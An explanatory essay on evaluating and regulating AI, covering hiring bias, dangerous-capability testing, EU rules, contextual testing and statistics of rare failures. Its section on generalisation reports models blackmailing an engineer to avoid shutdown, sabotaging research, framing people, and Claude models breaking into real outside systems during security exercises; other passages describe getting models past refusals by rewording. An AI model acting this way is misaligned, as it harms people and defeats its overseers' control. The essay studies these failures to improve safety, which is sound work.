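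The bias comes from what the model has learned, so the developer can still help reduce it by testing the model on pairs of CVs that differ only in the name and training it to treat them alike. But employers shouldn't rely on this without checking the results. Gao and colleagues found that racial bias reversed direction between model generations, which may mean that some developers overcorrected.

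Benefits advice involves a different kind of mistake. Suppose a claimant asks a chatbot whether a job of 12 hours a week will end her benefit. A wrong answer could lead her to turn down the job or leave her with an overpayment to repay. The model usually can't detect the error, because the rule may have changed since its training or may depend on details of her claim. The agency has the current rules and can supply them with each question, as GOV.UK Chat does with government pages, and its staff can correct some mistakes afterwards.

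The developer can contribute something more general, such as a model that keeps to the documents it is given and indicates when they don't contain the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude overreliance on flawed legal and medical advice from their argument, and say that studying models makes sense for harms of this kind. They mention an AI Democracy Projects investigation that found most models often answered election questions incorrectly. A result like that should discourage an agency from using the model for election advice. A good result would be less informative, because the agency's own system could still retrieve the wrong page.

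### What a developer can do before release

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model can do something harmful. For hacking, testers often use a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They usually switch off the model's safeguards against cyberattacks to find out what it can do even when it would normally refuse. For biology, they can give one group of people the model and another only the internet, and compare how far each group gets.

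OpenAI used this comparison in an early study of biological threats. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the study was much better than those with no baseline, but objected that it tested only whether people could find information. An attacker also needs a laboratory, reagents and equipment, and the study didn't show whether a model helps people get them. Capability tests are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one, since it may fail only because the testers didn't ask in the right way.

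If a test finds a dangerous ability, the most thorough remedy would be to remove it. "Unlearning" methods train a model to forget selected material. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined models that other researchers had trained to forget cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone with access to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) might therefore be able to recover it. Anthropic has also studied a way to isolate knowledge that has both peaceful and harmful uses in separate modules during the model's initial training on text. These modules can then be switched on or off, so in principle a developer could let a vaccine laboratory use knowledge that it withholds from the public.

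Refusal training is more common. The developer shows the model harmful requests together with suitable refusals, or lets it practise and rewards it for refusing. The training also needs harmless requests on similar topics, or the model will learn to refuse too much. Refusal training works best when a request looks dangerous, so it is much more effective against requests for nerve agent instructions than against requests for phishing emails.

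Users can often talk a model out of refusing, so developers add classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block some of them. Classifiers are part of the system rather than the model, so anyone who downloads the model's weights can run it without them.

Developers also try to train models to have general dispositions, such as honesty and concern for people outside the conversation. They can't write a rule for every situation, so they hope a model that has learned why some conduct is wrong will behave well in situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic, for example, has written a "constitution" that describes how its Claude models should act and why. Of the measures a developer can take before release, training general dispositions is the most likely to cover unforeseen uses, but only if the training carries over to them.

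### When rules should apply to the model

Wang and colleagues generally want the law to regulate uses and their consequences. Rules based on a model's technical properties, such as its size or the computation used to train it, are easy to check but often a poor guide to harm. A computation threshold can miss a bot that spreads misinformation but took little computation to train, and it can cover a harmless climate model that took a lot.

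Such rules can also push companies towards alternatives that are no safer. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted those made with recombinant DNA technology, which inserts or alters chosen genes. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops fell outside the rules, although they may be at least as risky.

Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on technical properties only under three conditions:

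1. Regulating uses and consequences must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question. Their example is nuclear safety, where a meltdown does so much lasting damage that the law has to control materials and plants in advance.
2. The risk must be severe and plausible, and must come from the technology or the way someone has configured it. Sexual images of real people without their consent are an example, because image generators produce them instantly, cheaply and in large numbers. The law could require the generators to have filters.
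3. The benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms. Supporters of a ban on facial recognition make this argument when they say that mass surveillance and wrongful arrests outweigh any gain in security.

Of the four hazards in the table, only help with biological weapons plausibly meets all three conditions. Laws against fraud apply to phishing whoever writes the email, and discrimination law applies to an employer's decision whichever tool it used. A public body can also be held responsible for its own advice. But punishing someone after a bio-engineered pandemic would do little to make up for the harm. Whether a rule to prevent such a pandemic meets the last condition depends on how much legitimate research it would obstruct.

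California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model was reasonably capable of causing or enabling critical harm. Wang and colleagues criticize the bill rather harshly, arguing that nobody can evaluate harm in the model alone. That objection is hard to reconcile with their own exception for catastrophic risks. If the law has to apply before anyone misuses a model, tests of what the model can do are likely to provide much of the evidence.

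Wang and colleagues object that a computation threshold can cover models such as climate models. The AI Act's threshold for models with systemic risk avoids this problem because it applies only to general-purpose models. It can still miss a model that reaches the same abilities with less computation, and Wang and colleagues want regulators to plan from the start to revise such thresholds.

Developers above the threshold can follow the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer can use it to show that it meets the Act's duties. The chapter on safety and security names four risks that every signatory with such a model must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Signatories must look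 for other systemic risks as well. Before release, they go through roughly these steps:

- They decide how much risk they will accept, with criteria that they can measure, such as what the model is able to do.
- They test the model and work out how it could lead to each kind of harm.
- They add safeguards and protect the model's weights from theft.
- They judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error, and hold back the model if it isn't.
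- They send a report with their reasoning to the EU's AI Office.

Some of these duties continue after release. The four named risks do not include biased hiring, and for most of them, testing the model can reveal a good deal before anyone has chosen a use for it.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause in Anthropic's own models and tried to fix it. They concluded that the problem arose mainly because nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats with a user, and good behaviour in chat had not carried over to the dilemmas, where the model worked alone and used tools such as email.

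The researchers then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. The amounts of training text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
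| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice to users about the users' own dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

In the advice examples, the AI never faces a dilemma or takes an action, and only helps a person who is tempted to break a rule or avoid oversight. Yet these examples worked as well as the largest set of close imitations, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, and without this step the rate was 19%.

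Kutasov and colleagues also checked the models with a broader automated audit. Training on close imitations of the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in the audit, while the model trained on advice did better on both. A developer that trains on its own test may therefore lose the ability to detect a problem it hasn't fixed. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar dilemmas, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from that training.

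Less direct training also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training, behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the model never needed the tools.

This is good evidence that safety training can carry over to a new kind of situation, but it doesn't show how far. The scenarios were fictional, most of the experiments used smaller Claude models, and the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that their tests miss. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This should worry companies that deploy models, because they often rename them in their products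 and few would expect that to affect safety.

Other results from 2026 are similarly mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training fixes for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a test that the agents hadn't trained for, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic notes in its summary that the researchers did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The gains in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments did survive further training, but that training was aimed at harmlessness, which is an easier test.

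*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) is less encouraging. Lindsey, writing in December for the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The earlier successes show that some training carries over well, but developers can't yet count on this, so they have to check each behaviour they care about in settings unlike the training.

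Even those checks can miss serious problems. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because they had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. In a separate British government test, where the models were deliberately given internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

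These conditions were unusual because the testers had asked the models to attack something and had switched off the normal safeguards. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. When Anthropic simulated one of the four incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the setting was simulated. Anthropic also found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

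## Choosing high-stakes contexts to test

The sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it, suggests that assessors need to examine only the contexts that matter most. The argument that there are too many contexts holds only if assessors must examine all of them.

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "tractable" in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Weidinger, Raji and colleagues were more cautious in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025), writing that evaluations cannot be "one size fits all" but that ad hoc, case-by-case approaches rarely scale. Assessors therefore need a method for choosing cases and some idea of how much they have left out.

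### Three levels of evaluation

The 2023 paper divides evaluation into three levels and uses misinformation to illustrate them:

- Capability is what the model or system can produce. An evaluator might count how often it states something false.
- Human interaction is what happens when people use it. Whether a false answer misleads anyone depends on who reads it, what they wanted it for, and whether the product labels its output clearly.
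- Systemic impact is the effect on society, the economy or the natural environment. False answers might damage trust in the news, or do little where people can turn to good fact-checkers.

Evaluators can work on all three levels at once. The last level matters because some harms are too small to detect in any single conversation and show up only when millions of people use a system.

Weidinger and Isaac (2023), in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI*, suggest that developers are best placed to test capability, while firms that build applications and public authorities can study how people use those applications, and governments and other outside groups can study the wider effects. They and their colleagues collected the safety evaluations that existed in October 2023 and found that 85.6% concerned capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

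That count is old, but the imbalance persists, at least in health. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of more than 760 papers that evaluated language models. The papers concentrated on accuracy and covered safety and real-world usefulness too little.

The three levels tell an assessor what to measure in a given context. They don't help much with deciding which contexts to measure.

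### Selecting the uses

A reasonable procedure has four steps:

1. List candidate uses. The sources are the law (such as the AI Act's list of high-risk uses), data on how people use the model, records of past incidents, and the groups whom the system could harm.
2. Rank the uses by how severe the harm could be, how often the use occurs, and how vulnerable the people affected are.
3. Test the highest-ranked uses with real users, or people much like them.
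4. Keep part of the budget for uses drawn at random from the rest of the list.

The list of high-stakes contexts needs several sources because each one misses something. Lawmakers can list only the uses they have thought of. Developers hold most of the usage data, and outsiders often can't see it. Incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported. If a landlord turns away a tenant on a chatbot's advice, for example, the tenant may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

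People who work with the affected groups can fill some of these gaps, but they have little time. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a health chatbot evaluation designed with five civil society organisations. The organisations wanted to contribute but had limited capacity for heavier work such as writing test questions or grading answers, so the researchers relied on short, focused interviews.

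Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, choose what to test by describing "critical user journeys". Each journey specifies a user, a goal and the steps to reach it, including likely kinds of misuse. For someone who types in symptoms, the main risk is that the answer fails to flag an emergency, although an alarmist answer also does harm. When a clinician uses AI to draft a discharge summary, the main risk is invented or missing facts. The paper explains the method clearly but offers no evidence that the method picks the right journeys.

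### How much of the harm the tests cover

Coverage can be defined as the share of expected harm that lies in the tested contexts. For each use $i$, the expected harm is

$$h_i = n_i \times p_i \times s_i$$

where $n_i$ is how often the use occurs, $p_i$ is the share of occasions that end in a harmful failure, and $s_i$ is the average harm from such a failure. Vulnerability enters through the last two terms, because vulnerable people may be more likely to act on a bad answer and may suffer more if they do. If $T$ is the set of tested uses, then

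$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} h_i}{\sum_{\text{all } i} h_i}$$

Suppose a model has only four uses and an assessor scores harm in points, where an embarrassing email counts as one point. The numbers are invented.

| Use | Times a month | Harmful failures | Points per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 800,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 | 400 |
| Homework help | 150,000 | 1 in 250 | 1 | 600 |
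| Tenancy advice | 50,000 | 1 in 250 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Medicine doses for children | 800 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 8,000 |

The total is 10,000 points. An assessor who tests only the questions about medicine, which make up less than 0.1% of requests, covers 80% of the expected harm. The other three uses account for the remaining 20%.

To rank uses by expected harm, the assessor needs their failure rates, which the tests are supposed to find. Suppose the developer sees its model's high scores on medical exams and guesses that answers about doses fail harmfully only once in 10,000 times. The expected harm falls from 8,000 points to 80, and the use drops to last place. Nobody tests it, so the wrong guess stays in the table.

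Leaving a use off the list distorts the calculation even more. If an unlisted use causes 30,000 points of harm, testing medicine doses actually covers 8,000 of 40,000 points, or 20%, but the assessor would still report 80%.

Three methods can reduce these problems. An assessor who doesn't know the failure rates can assume they are all equal, which in this example ties medicine doses with emails for first place. A small trial of every listed use would give better figures before the main tests begin. Random selection also helps, but slowly. If one of 50 lower-ranked uses is dangerous and nobody knows it, a random sample of five has a 10% chance of including it. Testing five new ones every quarter would cover all 50 in two and a half years.

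These draws should come from the list of uses. Randomly sampling everyday conversations serves a different purpose, and in this example it would produce mostly emails.

The points are also a value judgement. Someone has to decide that one child's overdose is as bad as a thousand embarrassing emails, and parents may disagree with the developer about that. High coverage doesn't make anyone safer by itself, because coverage is still 80% if the tests find a fault and nobody fixes it.

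### Medical questions, with and without the public

Cheap tests of a model alone can underestimate how often it fails when people use it. In a trial by Bean and colleagues, language models identified medical conditions very accurately when researchers gave them written scenarios directly. When members of the public acted out the scenarios with the same models, accuracy fell by more than half, to about the level of people who had no chatbot. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which summarises the result, attributes the gap to users' difficulty in giving the models the necessary details.

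The comparison with people who had no chatbot is especially useful because testing the model alone would have suggested a large benefit to the public, when in this task there was roughly none. However, the participants were acting, and someone with real chest pain may describe it more fully than someone working from a script.

Sayres and colleagues, at Google, studied people with health questions of their own. They began with interviews and trial sessions with 33 people. Many valued a chatbot that asked for more details, even if this delayed the answer by several turns. The researchers then built one that did so. In a blinded comparison, 130 people used this chatbot and an ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash chatbot in random order, spending at least three minutes with each. They rated the one that asked questions more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them.

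A better interface may therefore repair some of the damage, and the researchers found this one by watching people use it. But they measured what participants thought of the conversation and not whether they reached the right conclusion, and someone can enjoy a well-tailored conversation and still come away with the wrong diagnosis.

Trained users can get much more from a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which 68 students worked through cases of joint and immune disease. Students with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got it right and none of the others did.

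The two trials used different cases, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the trials suggest that "medical diagnosis" is too broad to be a single entry on an assessor's list, because a student knows which symptoms to mention and a patient may not.

Many published tests leave out the user. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and the NHS 111 online symptom checker on written cases, and 90% of their outputs matched the correct level of urgency. Both AI systems recognised all five emergencies, while the NHS checker sent one to a nurse's phone line. These results are encouraging, but after the trial by Bean and colleagues, it is hard to say how accurate the models would be with a worried patient who leaves out the important symptom.

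Asking people what they would do is a weak substitute for observing what they do. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, identified ten studies on checking symptoms and managing one's own care. Most of their evidence came from people's own reports of their views and use of chatbots, and the findings on whether people would follow a chatbot's advice were based largely on stated intentions.

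### Whether standard bias tests predict bias in use

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) checks whether common tests for gender bias predict bias in realistic tasks. One test gives the model a sentence such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asks who "he" is. The researchers then change "he" to "she" and see whether the model becomes less sure of the right answer. Another test measures how likely the model is to follow an occupation with a male or a female word. The paper calls these "trick tests" because people rarely ask a model such things except to provoke a biased answer.

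For comparison, the researchers had the models write bedtime stories, short descriptions of imaginary customers, and exercises for people learning English. Each text was about someone in one of 40 occupations, and the models wrote 30 or 64 versions for each occupation and task. The researchers counted pronouns to decide whether each character was male or female. They then calculated three measures of bias: how far the characters departed from an even split, how far they leaned towards men overall, and how closely they followed stereotypes.

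They tested seven models, including three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The middle-sized Llama was the least biased of the three on every standard test. Across three realistic tasks with three measures each, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while a model picked at random from the three would be the least biased in three on average.

The pattern was similar for the other four models, all from Google. These are old models, and nine comparisons among three of them can't rule out a weak relationship. The study also covered only one kind of bias and treated gender as either male or female. Still, a company that used the standard tests to choose its fairest model would have had no good reason for its choice.

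Results also differed between the realistic tasks. A model could do well on bedtime stories and badly on English exercises, even though the researchers measured the same bias in the same way. An assessor who tests only the highest-stakes uses would apparently learn little about this kind of bias in the rest, and should count only the tested uses as covered.

### Why a model can't be fair in general

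Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that a general-purpose language model cannot, across all its uses, meet the formal standards of fairness that researchers developed for single-purpose systems.

One standard requires that a system not have access to sensitive information such as gender. A lender can meet this standard by deleting the gender column from its records, but a language model learns from ordinary writing, which is full of clues to gender, age and nationality. Existing models can guess these attributes from people's Reddit posts. Another standard requires a search engine to divide attention fairly among the websites it lists. If a chatbot answers a question about roasting coffee without sending the reader to any website, there may be no attention to divide.

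Group fairness standards, which compare results between groups, run into a different problem, because whether a system meets them can depend on the population. Suppose a hiring tool puts forward 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones, whatever their gender. In one city, half of the men and half of the women who apply are qualified, so the tool selects 45% of each. In another, half of the men but only 30% of the women are qualified. The tool still selects 45% of the men, but its selection rate for women is now

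$$0.3 \times 80\% + 0.7 \times 10\% = 31\%$$

The impact ratio, which New York's bias audit also uses, falls from 1 to 0.69. The same tool treats equally qualified people alike in both cities, but it selects groups at equal rates in only one. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no nontrivial model can be fair for every population it might be used on.

Different uses also call for different information. A bank may want to ignore a customer's gender when it decides on a loan, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing everything connected with gender from a model to help the bank would make the model worse for the doctor. Anthis and colleagues say that current methods can't change such associations for one task without affecting the others. A system that feeds one model's output into another may also be unfair, even if each model is fair on its own.

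"Impossibility" is a strong word for this argument. Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop it mathematically and that new standards designed for general-purpose models might avoid the problems. They also leave open how closely a model could satisfy the standards in practice. The argument does establish fairly well that a developer can't certify a model once as fair for every use. But an employer may still be able to make a particular hiring tool acceptably fair for its own applicants.

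Anthis and colleagues recommend that developers share information about how people actually use their models and how the models respond. They recommend that evaluators test fairness in specific uses and connect each measurement to a harm that somebody could suffer. Because each test takes a lot of work, they also want AI to help run more of them, with affected people involved in the design. They warn that an AI evaluator may have the same blind spots as the model it is checking.

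### Testing real applications in Singapore

In a Singapore pilot of contextual testing from February to May 2025, the government-backed AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot and a tool for screening job candidates. Testers had to examine the whole application, not just the model inside it, according to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025).

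Participants decided what to test in two ways. Some started from a long, general list of AI risks and rated each one for their application, which helps if a regulator later asks for the reasons. Others started from what mattered to the deployer and the people affected, which was often faster. The testers of a Malaysian customer-service chatbot took the second approach and focused on answers that might offend local religious, cultural or racial sensitivities, which a general safety test could easily leave out.

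Many of the projects took 50 to 100 hours of work in total, over two to four weeks, although a few took hundreds of hours. At 100 hours each, testing the 50 highest-ranked uses of a model would take 5,000 hours, or about three people working for a year. Testing all 120,000 combinations in the earlier invented example would take more than 6,000 people a year. This difference is probably the best practical argument for selecting uses by stakes. These figures are for fairly small technical tests, usually with a few hundred test cases. Trials with members of the public would take more work.

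Finding suitable test data was a major challenge for 13 of the 17 participants. Grading the answers was also hard, and most testers used language models as judges because human experts were slow and expensive. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* found reason to be cautious about this, since human and AI judges of its health chatbots agreed only weakly about accuracy and, for at least one AI judge, hardly at all about helpfulness. The Singapore testers generally had people check the automated judges.

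Testing one application closely can reveal errors that don't show in its final output. Changi General Hospital, for example, uses a language model to summarise reports on bowel examinations and recommend follow-up under medical guidelines. The testing firm, SoftServe, compared the application's output with answers prepared by experts for about 100 past reports. It checked both the final recommendations and the extracted facts, such as the number of growths. AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) reports that the recommendation was sometimes right even though a fact was wrong. Different facts can lead to the same recommendation, so a mistake that makes no difference for one patient may have serious consequences for another.

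If the testers had checked only the recommendations, they would have counted those cases as successes. The work took around 30 hours, and the testers thought 100 reports were too few to capture the variety of real ones.

The public knows rather little about how well the 17 applications performed, because only the deployers and testers have the results. Other hospitals can use the lessons about method, but they can't see how often this application was wrong. The organisations in the pilot also may not be the ones whose systems could do the most harm. Twelve of the 17 applications were for an organisation's own staff.

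A permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). The latest group includes some high-stakes uses, such as a chatbot that gives children early emotional support and another that junior doctors can ask about medication doses. Singapore has also announced a scheme to accredit testers. But according to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), applications are accepted partly because they would teach the organisers something new, and participants can choose not to involve a regulator. These terms are sensible for attracting volunteers, but they mean the sandbox can't be relied on to reach the most dangerous uses.

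Other programmes have come closer to some steps of the procedure. When Google and the Singapore government tested AI agents for about four months from August 2025, they chose three uses with different levels of risk, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents*. Britain's AI Airlock has tested medical AI in the settings where it would operate, such as hospitals. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* describes doctors working alongside the AI with anonymised patient data but not using its output to make decisions about patients. This protects patients but does not show how doctors would behave if they could follow the AI's advice.

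## Estimating failure rates across everyday use

An assessor who chooses which uses to test by their stakes learns little about the others. To cover those as well, the assessor can draw a random sample of requests from the deployment distribution, the full mix of requests a system receives, and count how often the system fails. If 3% of requests are about tax, about 3% of the sample will be too, even if nobody thought of tax as a use.

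Suppose each use $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of all requests and fails at a rate $p_c$. The overall failure rate is

$$p = \sum_c w_c \, p_c$$

The share of failures in a random sample estimates the average failure rate $p$ directly, so the assessor doesn't need to know any of the terms on the right. The margin of error also doesn't depend on the number of uses. If 1% of 10,000 sampled requests fail, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%, whether the model has 50 uses or 120,000.

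### What a clean sample allows

Often the sample contains no failures at all. If a system fails at rate $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

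$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is a 95% upper bound. A system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such samples.

Doctors have used the rule for decades. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations, and noted that it works for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication can rule out a complication rate above about 1%, but not a rate of 0.5%.

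Test results without failures are less reassuring for AI because people use it so much. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but the tests can't show this.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the assessor notices every failure. An assessor learns less from 10,000 rewordings of the same hundred questions than from 10,000 separate requests. If the assessor notices only half of the failures, the bound doubles to $6/n$.

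Bounding the failure rate in each context separately takes many more tests. To show that a model fails less than 0.1% of the time in one context, an assessor needs 3,000 tests with no failures, or 3 million tests for 1,000 contexts. Even then, if the true rate were exactly 0.1% everywhere, about 50 of the 1,000 contexts would pass by luck. To be 95% confident of all the bounds at once, the assessor would need roughly 10 million tests.

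Drug-safety specialists face a smaller version of this problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they apply the same rule to subgroups of patients, such as an age group, where the smaller sample gives a weaker bound. Adding such bounds together to get a total would be a mistake. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that each bound is pessimistic and that combining them compounds the pessimism. If the 1,000 contexts were equally common, 3 million tests without a failure would bound the overall failure rate at one in a million, a thousand times lower than the bound for each context.

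Running three million tests may be feasible if software grades the answers. One person spending a minute on each answer would need about 25 working years. Collecting 3,000 realistic requests in each of 1,000 contexts is probably harder than grading.

A random sample doesn't solve this, because it includes few examples of any rare use. In the earlier invented example, questions about medicine doses for children made up less than 0.1% of requests but accounted for most of the expected harm. A random sample of 10,000 requests would include about eight of them. If the model gives a harmful answer to one such question in 100, there is a 92% chance that all eight answers are harmless. Eight harmless answers are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%.

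The usual remedy is stratified sampling. The assessor draws extra requests from the rare use, say 3,000 questions about doses, and then weights them by their actual share of all requests when calculating the overall rate. But someone has to know about the use first, so the assessor still has to do some of the work of choosing contexts.

### Forecasting failures that the tests did not produce

Counting failures doesn't show how likely a model was to fail on the requests it passed. If a model refuses a dangerous request, the test records a pass, whether the model would refuse every time or comply on one attempt in 50. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances of failure to estimate how the model will behave when it receives many more requests.

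They start with the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one find $S(\psi)$, the share of queries that score higher. The logarithm of this share tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises, so fit the line $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $a$ is negative.
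4. Extend the line. The worst of $n$ queries should have about the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds, so set $S(\psi)$ to $1/n$ and solve.

The result is

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

where $p_n$ is the forecast elicitation probability of the worst query among $n$. The straight line has some support from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

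Here is an invented example. The first two rows are measurements and the rest follow from the formula.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures. But the forecast is that a million queries would likely include one that causes a failure about one time in 20.

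Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, using 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A language model wrote up to 100,000 different queries for each question. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. Forecasts that are too low are the worse mistake for safety, and the method made them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

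Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute but misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term, 75% of the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often be representative, but acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and people find new uses for it. They also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas popular models receive billions.

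Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, got a less favourable result on real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. These were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

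One explanation they give is that a small test set can lack a whole kind of input. Suppose one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards. A million test prompts will probably include none of these, while ten billion real ones will include about a hundred. The line then describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully won't reveal the others. This can happen even when both sets come from the same distribution, so meeting that assumption isn't enough to make the estimate reliable.

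Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, their training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model guards a password and about 14 in a maze with rare traps. The worst-case risk fell too. They haven't tried the method on language models above 8 billion parameters. Training against a risk score could also teach a model to fail in ways the score doesn't measure.

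### Making rare failures easier to find

Another approach is to produce rare failures on purpose and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version of it, which gives harmful answers much more often. They collect $k$ answers from the unsafe version and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it:

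$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)} \, h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the unsafe version is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This technique, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than asking the original model repeatedly.

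Testing only one reply to each request can be misleading. When the researchers took only the most likely reply from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When they drew 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

Wording mattered even more. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of the rewordings. A failure rate for a single request therefore means little unless the assessor has also sampled the ways people might phrase it.

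Angell and colleagues tested their method on small models and fixed sets of prompts, and left estimating failure rates for ordinary requests to later work. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

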